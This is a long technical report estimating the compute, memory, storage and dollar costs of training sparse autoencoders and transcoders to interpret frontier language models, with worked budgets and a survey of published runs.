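# What interpretability costs at frontier scale and who will pay for it

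## What is being bought and how its cost is counted

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained model computes internally. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusted little by little until the model predicted text well. No engineer chose what each number should do. Researchers can record every step of the model's calculation, but it is hard to work out what the steps mean. Money spent on an interpretability project buys a partial explanation, which consists of a list of concepts that the model represents and a way to see which of them are active on a given piece of text.

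### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. Each part adds an adjustment to the list instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its length is the model's width, *d*. At the top of the stack, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer.

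Reading an activation one number at a time works only sometimes, because many single units of a network (neurons) respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studies Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses that would explain why they do. One is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. The other, superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions.

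The packing is possible because, although at most *d* directions in *d* dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, vastly more can be almost perpendicular. That is enough as long as few concepts are active at once, because measuring an activation along one direction then picks up only a little interference from the others. But a concept's direction usually involves many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many concepts and has no clear meaning of its own.

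### The sparse autoencoder and its relatives

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the first one's activations, that undoes the packing as far as it can. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large stock. A feature is one unit of this second network, and ideally it is active only when one recognisable concept is present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, write the basic version in two lines:

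```
encoder:   z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc )
decoder:   x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre
```

Here *x* is the activation, a list of *d* numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has *n* rows, one for each feature. Subtracting an offset, b_pre, from *x* and multiplying the result by W_enc gives each feature a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which leaves *z*, a list of *n* feature strengths. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction for each feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

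Training adjusts both matrices to shrink ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without some such pressure the network could rebuild *x* out of thousands of weakly active features, which would be no easier to read than the original. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with a blunter device called TopK: keep the *k* highest scores, set all others to zero. (They also say "latent" where others say "feature".)

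Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. One feature in Claude responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others related to deception or to security holes in code, which are the kind a safety team would most want. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

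A lab pays for all *n* features but may get far fewer. About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by changing the initialization and adding a loss term that reactivates dead features.

The two matrices together hold 2*nd* weights, so the cost grows with the width of the activations the SAE reads. This is one reason Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream, which is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer. At a residual stream width of 16,384, an SAE with a million features still has about 34 billion weights, and it covers one point in one layer. At frontier scale, the cost depends mainly on coverage, meaning how many of a model's layers, sites and features an effort includes.

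An SAE is one kind of dictionary, a trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features. A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it describes the layer's computation and not just its activations. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later layers. A probe is a simple classifier, much smaller than any dictionary, that detects one chosen property from activations, such as whether a user is asking for help with something dangerous. An interpretable architecture is itself a model, which its makers design and train from the start so that people can understand its parts. One example is the weight-sparse model, in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. It costs far more to train than an ordinary model of similar ability.

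### What the buyer pays

People usually quote the cost of training compute, the arithmetic used to produce the dictionary or the readable model. This cost is the easiest to count but not always the largest. There are also memory and storage costs, because the chips have to hold the dictionary during training and a disk may have to hold the activations it trains on.

Interpretability can also reduce performance. A dictionary's reconstruction of a model's activations is never exact, so the model predicts text worse when the reconstruction replaces them. This drop is called the fidelity loss. It doesn't affect customers if the dictionary is only applied to a copy of the activations, but it indicates how much of the model's computation the dictionary has missed. The loss is more serious with an interpretable architecture, because customers use the readable model itself.

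The last cost is recurring work. People or other models have to label the features and check the labels. Running a dictionary alongside a deployed model adds computation for every token. A new model has different activations, so a lab that wants to analyze it in the same way has to pay for at least part of the work again.

### Two rules for counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying activations by weights, also called parameters. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Running a model with *N* parameters therefore takes about 2*N* FLOP per token.

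Training takes more compute because, after each forward pass, the computer has to work out how every weight should change. This backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because one round of multiplications carries the error signal back through the layers and another turns it into a correction for each weight. The forward pass takes 2*N* operations per token and the backward pass takes 4*N*, for a total of 6*N*, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. The total for a model's main training run is its pretraining compute, the natural baseline for the compute used in everything else a lab might do to that model.

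Both rules leave out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. That part grows with the length of the text, so the rules give estimates that are too low for very long documents. The error is tolerable because the budget has much bigger uncertainties.

The same reasoning applies to dictionaries, since they are networks too. Templeton and colleagues note that, at a fixed width, the compute for an SAE scales with the number of features times the number of training steps. This follows from the 6*ND* rule because the feature count sets the number of parameters.

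In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* in both rules means the active parameters, the ones used on a given token. A layer in such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts' weights aren't used on that token, so compute depends only on the active parameters. Memory still has to hold all the parameters, so a model that uses an eighth of them on each token needs as much compute as a model an eighth of its size, but enough memory for its full size.

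### The reference model

Labs rarely publish the dimensions of their best models. Templeton and colleagues, for example, withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots. A worked budget therefore has to start from an invented model, which this report calls the reference model and uses only to make the calculations concrete.

The model is dense, meaning every parameter is active on every token. It has 120 layers and a width of *d* = 16,384. In a standard layout, each layer has about 4*d*² attention weights and 8*d*² MLP weights, so the total is 12 × 16,384² × 120, or *N* ≈ 3.9 × 10¹¹. Running the model takes about 7.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Pretraining it on *D* = 15 trillion tokens takes 6*ND*, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

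The reference model takes about a third of 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which seems realistic for late 2026. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post on Anthropic's pretraining progress that the company's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post states that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many of them "used considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining.

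Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, though, and works through a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the Opus 4 models, one size down, Nesov guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, or roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and hardware, and Nesov had just revised them by a factor of four. If they are about right, the reference model used half the compute of an Opus-sized run and perhaps a ninth of the largest, so it is probably best to treat it as a mid-sized frontier model.

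A single training run is also only part of what a lab spends on compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. If interpretability used a tenth as much compute as one training run, it would therefore use much less than a tenth of the lab's total.

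### From FLOP to dollars

Converting FLOP to dollars takes three more numbers: a chip's hourly rent, its top speed, and its utilisation, the share of that speed a real job achieves. The chip here is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many AI data centres use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's implied rental price at $2.95 per hour in late November 2026. The other two numbers are assumptions: a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, close to Nvidia's rating, and a utilisation of 40%.

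One GPU-hour then delivers 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $2.05 million. Pretraining the reference model takes 24 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 GPUs for a little over three months, and costs about $72 million. Running the finished model over a billion tokens, as a team might do to collect activations, costs about $1,600.

The estimate changes a fair amount with the inputs. At 30% utilisation, the training run costs $96 million. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53, which would put the run between $67 million and $86 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's speed and could cut the cost by up to half. Renting newer chips does not necessarily reduce the cost. In late November, the B200 was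 priced at $9.52 an hour, more than three times the price of an H100, for somewhat over twice the 16-bit speed. A lab that owns its chips or signed a long contract probably pays a lower rate. The estimate covers only chip time for one successful run, so it excludes salaries and failed attempts.

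## The compute needed to train a dictionary

To train a dictionary, a lab runs the model on text to produce activations, then adjusts the dictionary until it can reconstruct them. For large dictionaries, the second step usually takes more compute. The compute for that step depends on the number of features *n*, the width *d* of the activations, and the number of training tokens *T*.

### From two matrices to a FLOP count

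An SAE has 2*nd* weights, so by the 6*ND* rule, training it takes 12*nd* FLOP per token. A transcoder has two matrices of the same shape and takes the same compute.

Most of this arithmetic is avoidable, which is easier to see when it is broken into its parts. For each token, the computer multiplies by an *n*-by-*d* matrix six times, at about 2*nd* FLOP each:

- the encoder scores every feature;
- the decoder rebuilds the activation from the feature strengths;
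- the reconstruction error yields a correction for each decoder weight;
- the error signal passes back through the decoder to the feature strengths;
- the error signal yields a correction for each encoder weight;
- the error signal passes back through the encoder to the offset b_pre.

If a hundred features out of 16 million are active, nearly all the numbers in the middle four multiplications are zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip the zeros. For the offset, they add up the error signals over a batch of tokens before multiplying, so they multiply once per batch instead of once per token. Only the encoder's scoring remains, because finding the highest-scoring features requires scoring them all. The compute then falls towards 2*nd* FLOP per token, a sixth of the dense figure. In practice, the encoder's forward pass took up much of their compute. The extra loss term that revives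 dead features added about 10%.

Producing the activations also takes compute. Running the whole model takes 2*N* FLOP per token, or less if the dictionary reads a lower layer and the run can stop there. Training one dictionary densely takes more compute than a full run when 12*nd* exceeds 2*N*, or when *n* exceeds *N*/6*d*. For the reference model, that threshold is 3.9 million features, or about 24 million with routines that skip the zeros.

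In small experiments, running the model therefore often takes more compute than training the dictionary. For Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, the crossover is near 190,000 features, and a trial SAE may have only 16,000. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports consistent timings. Training an SAE on one H100 took about three hours for 300 million tokens of a language model's activations, but only 20 to 30 minutes for 200 million artificial samples, which need no language model. Training on the activations took roughly five times as long per sample, though the dictionaries for the artificial data were also small, at 4,096 features.

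One run of the model can supply activations for dictionaries at every layer. If a lab trains one dictionary per layer, training them all takes more compute than running the model once each dictionary exceeds only *n* = 2*d* features, or 32,768 in the reference model. So when a lab trains dictionaries across many layers of a large model, running the model accounts for a small share of the compute.

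The compute needed to run the model is no longer minor when the training method also tries to preserve the model's predictions, because the error signal then has to travel back through the frozen model. This takes another 2*N* FLOP per token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses several losses of this sort and reports a total of 14*N* + 12*P* FLOP per token, where *P* is the number of transcoder weights, compared with 2*N* + 6*P* for ordinary dense training.

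### The cost as a share of pretraining

Suppose a lab trains one dictionary at each of a model's *L* layers. Dense training takes 12*ndLT* FLOP. Pretraining takes 6*ND*, and since a standard dense model has about 12*d*²*L* parameters, that equals 72*d*²*LD*. Dividing one by the other gives:

```
share of pretraining  =  12 n d L T / (72 d² L D)  =  (n / 6d) × (T / D)
```

The share of pretraining compute needed to train a dictionary for every layer depends on how many times wider each dictionary is than the activations, and on how many tokens it trains on compared with the model. The number of layers cancels out. For dictionaries with 131,072 features, eight times the reference model's width, each trained on 8 billion tokens, the share is 1.33 × 0.00053, or about 0.07% for all 120 layers. Running the model once over the same tokens adds *T*/3*D*, or about 0.02%.

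The share for a single dictionary is smaller by a factor of *L*. Software that skips the zeros completely reduces the share by a factor of six. The share is higher in a mixture-of-experts model, because pretraining takes less compute but the dictionary's input activations are just as wide.

An SAE closer in scale to the largest published efforts would have 16.8 million features (2²⁴) and train on one layer of the reference model for 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues used these feature and token counts on GPT-4.

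- Dense training takes 12 × 16.8 million × 16,384 = 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. That is about 0.4% of pretraining, and about $270,000 at the H100 rate.
- Running the model over 40 billion tokens takes up to 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.09% of pretraining and about $63,000.
- If the routines skip all the zeros, the dictionary's part falls to 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $45,000, which is less than the cost of the activations.

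The whole job therefore costs between $110,000 and $330,000 in chip time. That is small for a lab that spends $72 million on the model, but it covers only one layer. Repeating the dense version at all 120 layers would take about 45% as much compute as pretraining. The dictionary also has 550 billion weights, more than the 390 billion in the model it describes.

### What published runs have used

The SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet date from 2024, and both models are now several generations old. Anthropic later trained cross-layer transcoders on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used them to trace how the model reaches particular answers.

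Google DeepMind has published the broadest set of dictionaries, trained on its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) includes SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) does the same for five Gemma 3 models and adds transcoders.

The 2026 runs below used much smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for cross-layer transcoders. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses SAEs to choose training data, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines how far transcoder features differ from ordinary neurons.

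| Run | Model | Features | Layers | Tokens | Stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | one | 40 billion | — |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million (three SAEs) | one | — | — |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | over 30 million in total, 16,000 to 1 million each | all, at three sites (27B: three layers) | 4 to 16 billion each | about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training |
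| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | up to 30 million, cross-layer | all | about 16 billion | — |
| McDougall and colleagues, December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 and 262,000 at every layer, up to 1 million at four | all, at three sites | — | — |
| Draye and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.05 million, cross-layer | all 16 | 300 million | 136 H100-hours |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks*, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | 64 times the width | one | 80 GB of text | 116 A100-hours |
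| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | five transcoders | all | — | about 140 H200-hours |
| Small trial run | Gemma 2 2B | six SAEs of 16,000 | one | 200 million | about $1 |

Gemma Scope is the most useful entry for budgeting because its developers compared the total compute used to train it with that of two language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the release announcement, puts the total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute a larger model used to produce labels for Gemma's training. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3.

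The 15% and 20% figures correspond to nearly the same amount of compute. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* rule gives about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.6 × 10²². GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²².

The dictionary formula gives nearly the same total. Applying 12*ndT once to each combination of model, layer, site and width in the release gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The release has a little over 400 such combinations but more than 2,000 SAEs, because Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs for each combination, with different numbers of active features. Five SAEs per combination would bring the total to about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

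Training one SAE with 131,072 features at each layer of Gemma 2 9B takes only about half a percent of that model's training compute. Covering three sites per layer, about five sparsity levels, extra widths and a second model raised the total to 15%. These additions are reasonable, since nobody knows in advance which sparsity level will give the most useful features. A lab that budgets for only one SAE per layer is assuming that it will get every setting right the first time.

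Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports over a trillion trained parameters and describes the release as the largest of its kind by an AI lab, to the company's knowledge. The SAEs that cover every layer and site of the 27B model hold about a trillion weights, counting two widths and two sparsity levels. If each was trained densely on 8 billion tokens, as most of the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope were, training them all would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of the compute used to pretrain Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the 8 billion figure is a guess, and it leaves out the transcoders and the smaller models.

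Although the suite covers every layer, its million-feature SAEs exist at only four depths per model, and only on the residual stream. Elsewhere the largest dictionaries have 262,144 features, about 49 times the width of the 27B model. By comparison, the GPT-4-sized SAE in the worked case above is 1,024 times as wide as the reference model.

Small dictionaries are cheap enough for a student to train. Training six SAEs with 16,000 features each on 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations cost about a dollar in total, including generating the activations. The formulas give two or three dollars at the H100 rate used here, which is close enough for a run this small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, which took about 12 H100-hours, or $35, per SAE.

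At this scale, most of the money goes to experiments. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists about 300 H200-hours for training runs and sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, more than twice what the five all-layer transcoders took. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training the SAEs on language-model activations took 84 H100-hours and evaluating them took 500 to 650. Evaluation was the subject of that paper, however, and most projects would do less of it.

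GPU-hours are only a rough measure of how much arithmetic a training run performs. *Teach the Way It Thinks* reports two SAEs trained on the same text with the same ratio of features to model width. The SAE for Qwen3-1.7B took 116 A100-hours, while the one for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352, even though that model is slightly smaller.

### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

A feature in an ordinary transcoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, each of length *d*. A cross-layer feature needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. Features in the first layer have *L* decoder vectors and features in the last have one, for an average of (*L* + 1)/2. With *F* features per layer, the weights add up to:

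```
encoders:   F d L
decoders:   F d L (L + 1) / 2
```

The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. At the reference model's depth of 120 layers, an average feature has 61.5 vectors instead of two, so dense training takes about 31 times as much compute per feature.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders on two open models. For Gemma 2 2B, a transcoder with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. For Gemma 2 9B, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3,844 H100-hours. Multiplying the weight count above by six and by the number of tokens gives a figure about 5% higher in both cases. At $2.95 per H100-hour, these runs would cost about $620 and $11,300.

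These amounts are small, but they equal 1.2% and 1.6% of the two models' pretraining compute, and each covers only one cross-layer transcoder, trained on fewer tokens than any SAE in Gemma Scope. The feature counts are totals across all layers, so five million features over 42 layers is about 119,000 per layer.

A cross-layer transcoder takes more compute per feature, but it reduces duplication. When a model carries the same concept through many layers, separate transcoders tend to learn a copy of it at each one. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a prompt that asks which country matches Copenhagen. With a transcoder per layer, the explanation contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. Because it needs fewer features in total, it matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders trained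 with the same compute, depending on the measure. The 31-fold figure therefore overstates the difference for anyone who wants a given quality of explanation rather than a given number of features.

Skipping the zeros also saves much more here, because the decoders make up nearly all of the weights. In the best case, it cuts compute by a factor of about *L*/2. McDougall and colleagues used a version of the routines from Gao and colleagues and found that effective compute then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, though the number of weights still grew with the square. Ameisen and colleagues had not built such routines. They note that their activation function, JumpReLU, which zeroes every score below a learned threshold, also sends training signals to some inactive features, so skipping those features would change the training. They thought this might not matter but had not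 tested it.

McDougall and colleagues say that multi-layer dictionaries take much more compute to train than single-layer ones, even with the faster routines. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

For the 2026 open replication, which is on a similar scale, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours or about $400. Based on the weight count, dense training on 300 million tokens needs only about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 25 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. If the run went through its tokens once, its utilisation was about 8%.

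Network traffic may be part of the reason. Ameisen and colleagues note that in their set-up a cross-layer transcoder does the same arithmetic per chip as per-layer transcoders but moves *L* times as much data between chips. A lab with a good systems team should do better than 8%, but the 40% assumed in the worked case is probably optimistic for a first attempt.

### How many features and tokens a dictionary needs

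All of the formulas take *n* and *T* as given. To choose them, researchers train many small dictionaries and fit a curve that predicts how the error falls as the dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on GPT-4 as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. For the best dictionary at a given compute budget, they found:

```
L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)
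```

*C* is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is error that more compute would not remove, and the rest is reducible. Because the exponent is very small, ten times the compute removes only about 18% of the reducible error (10^(−0.084) = 0.82). Halving the reducible error takes about 3,800 times the compute.

The fitted power law implies that a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4's whole pretraining would still have an error of 0.146. That is a long extrapolation, since the fitted runs used very roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of that compute. But the slope suggests that a lab can't fix a poor dictionary just by using a few times more compute. Templeton and colleagues also found a power law on Claude 3 Sonnet, using a loss that combines reconstruction error and sparsity.

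Gao and colleagues had doubts about choosing a dictionary this way. Stopping at the lowest loss for a given amount of compute makes sense for a language model, because its predictions are what people want. But people train a dictionary to get its features, and reconstruction is only a means to that end. A larger dictionary reaches a low error more easily, and it can do so while its features are still undertrained. The alternative is to train until the error stops falling. Gao and colleagues thought the ideal was somewhere between the two.

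The number of tokens needed to train a dictionary to convergence grew as about *n*^0.65 on GPT-4 and about *n*^0.6 on the much smaller GPT-2, where *n* is the number of features in the dictionary. Compute per token is proportional to *n*, so total compute on GPT-4 grows as about *n*^1.65. Ten times as many features then need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. This trend can't continue forever, because tokens grow more slowly than features and each feature would eventually have too few examples to learn from.

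The team ran out of compute before the 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 converged. One of their sweeps allows a rough guess at how far short it fell. Dictionaries with about 65,000 features converged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate. If the tokens needed grow as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features, 16.8 million features would need roughly 75 to 290 billion. The actual run used 40 billion. On the reference model, the dense training compute for one layer would rise from 0.4% of pretraining compute to between 0.7% and 2.8%. I would not put much weight on the exact range, but 40 billion tokens looks like a minimum.

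What the extra features buy depends on *k*, the number allowed to be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted a joint formula for dictionaries trained to convergence:

```
L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n)
          + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)
```

The first term is the reducible error and the second is the floor. Increasing the number of features tenfold removes about 31% of the reducible error at *k* = 32 and about 44% at *k* = 256, though at *k* = 256 each activation takes eight times as many features to explain. The floor in this fit is between 0.16 and 0.20 for *k* from 32 to 512, well above the 0.09 in the compute formula. The two fits give different limits, so at least one limit is wrong. This is another reason to use the fits for slopes within the tested range and not for predictions about a perfect dictionary.

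Anthropic's results also favour putting more of any increase in the compute budget into features than into training tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of features grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps slightly more slowly than features, though they call their settings rough guesses.

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, with *k* fixed at 32. The larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as features were added. A lab that reuses last year's feature count on a bigger model should therefore expect a worse dictionary. If it has to double the number of features to reach the same error, the *n*^1.65 rule implies about three times the compute at the same width, and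 more if the new model is also wider.

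## Memory, storage and ways to cut the bill

A frontier lab can easily afford the compute for one large dictionary, but training it also takes a lot of memory and storage. The dictionary's weights have to be held in GPU memory during training, and the activations it trains on are usually stored on disk. Memory and disk need separate budgets because most techniques that reduce one don't reduce the other.

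### Fitting the dictionary on GPUs

On the reference model, 16.8 million features require 5.5 × 10¹¹ weights. Training needs four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its latest correction, and two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, uses to set the size of each step. Researchers call the two averages the optimiser state. At 32-bit precision the four numbers take 16 bytes, or 8.8 terabytes (TB) across all the weights. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes (GB), so storing these numbers takes at least 110 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process tokens.

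Processing tokens takes more memory, because the encoder gives every feature a score for every token in the batch. Gao and colleagues found that these scores filled much of the memory once their code skipped the zeros in other steps. They mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens. An SAE with 16.8 million features would produce 2.2 trillion scores for a batch that size, or 4.4 TB in 16-bit precision. They split their largest SAE 512 ways. The same split here would put about 17 GB of dictionary and up to 9 GB of scores on each GPU.

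Splitting a dictionary like this, known as sharding, spreads the memory across GPUs without reducing the total. Each GPU takes a slice of the features, scores them, and passes on only its share of the reconstruction. Alternatively, every GPU can hold a full copy of the dictionary and process different tokens, but then the GPUs have to exchange a correction for every weight at each step. Lieberum and colleagues sliced by feature for all but their smallest SAEs. With 131,072 features on eight of Google's older TPU chips, they reached about 51% of the chips' top speed. Sharding efficiently takes some engineering, and Gao and colleagues say a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

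GPU memory determines the smallest cluster that can do the job, but has much less effect on the price. Dense training takes about 92,000 GPU-hours, which is five weeks on 110 H100s or a little over a week on 512. The minimum cluster size hardly matters to a lab with tens of thousands of GPUs, but it probably determines whether a university group can do the project at all.

Cross-layer transcoders need much more memory because of their extra decoder vectors. The one Draye and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B has about 20 billion weights. At 16 bytes each, the weights take up 330 GB, which fits on their eight H100s but not on one. A cross-layer transcoder with 16.8 million features in total on the reference model would need 270 TB, the memory of about 3,400 H100s.

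### Keeping activations on disk

An activation in the reference model has 16,384 numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 32 kilobytes per token per layer, so storing one layer's activations for 40 billion tokens takes 1.3 petabytes (PB). Storing all 120 layers would take 157 PB. Training transcoders would double that, because a transcoder needs both the input and the output of its layer.

Published totals are in the same range. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 100 tebibytes of activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) for the whole of Gemma Scope. They used 32-bit numbers, so 16-bit storage would have halved these totals. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reports about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for Gemma Scope.

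Storing activations can cost more than the compute, so a budget based only on FLOP can leave out the larger expense. At $20 per TB per month, which is close to ordinary cloud prices, keeping Gemma Scope's activations would cost about $450,000 a month, while its compute would cost about $135,000 in total at the H100 rate. Google surely pays less for storage because it owns its disks.

A training run also has to read the data quickly and in random order. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 gibibyte per second to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B busy, so they built servers that read each activation once and passed it to several training jobs. The order matters because neighbouring tokens resemble one another, and an SAE can pick up patterns from the sequence. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a 2024 Anthropic post, describes shuffling 100 TB. At first every job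 read the whole dataset, which eventually took days. Anthropic replaced this with repeated passes, each of which splits the shuffle into pieces a hundred times smaller. In the post's example, three passes can handle 1 PB and four can handle 100 PB. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within groups of about a million activations and guessed, without testing it, that a perfect shuffle would add little.

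### Storing activations or regenerating them

A lab can avoid storing activations by rerunning the model whenever it needs them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs at will and try different sparsity levels. They would regenerate activations if disk space were short, the disks were slow, or they knew all the right settings in advance.

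For one layer of the reference model, a month of storage costs about $26,000 at the cloud price above, and regenerating 40 billion tokens costs up to $63,000. The difference is well under tenfold. But the $63,000 assumes 40% utilisation, and a real run may fall well below that and cost more.

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire modified SGLang, software for serving language models at high speed, to move activations off the GPU while the model kept running. An eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. A more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 TB.

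Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so the 2*N* rule gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the job. If the GPUs were as fast as an H100, their utilisation was about 11%. At that rate, regenerating the reference model's activations would cost about $230,000, which is nine times the monthly storage bill and close to the ratio Lieberum and colleagues found. The advantage of storage grows with model size, because compute per token grows faster than activation width.

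The comparison reverses if a lab wants every layer at once. Storing all 157 PB would cost about $3.1 million a month, while one run of the model produces activations for all 120 layers. But to avoid storing those activations, the lab would have to train all 120 dictionaries side by side, which would take about 13,000 H100s just to hold the dictionaries. Most labs would probably work through a few layers at a time and delete the activations after each batch.

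### Replaying and compressing the activations

Storing fewer activations may work nearly as well. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) distinguish the total number of activations an SAE sees in training from the number of distinct ones. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,000 to 128,000 features and up to 1.28 billion training tokens. Some SAEs saw a new activation every time, while others reused a small buffer up to 128 times. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

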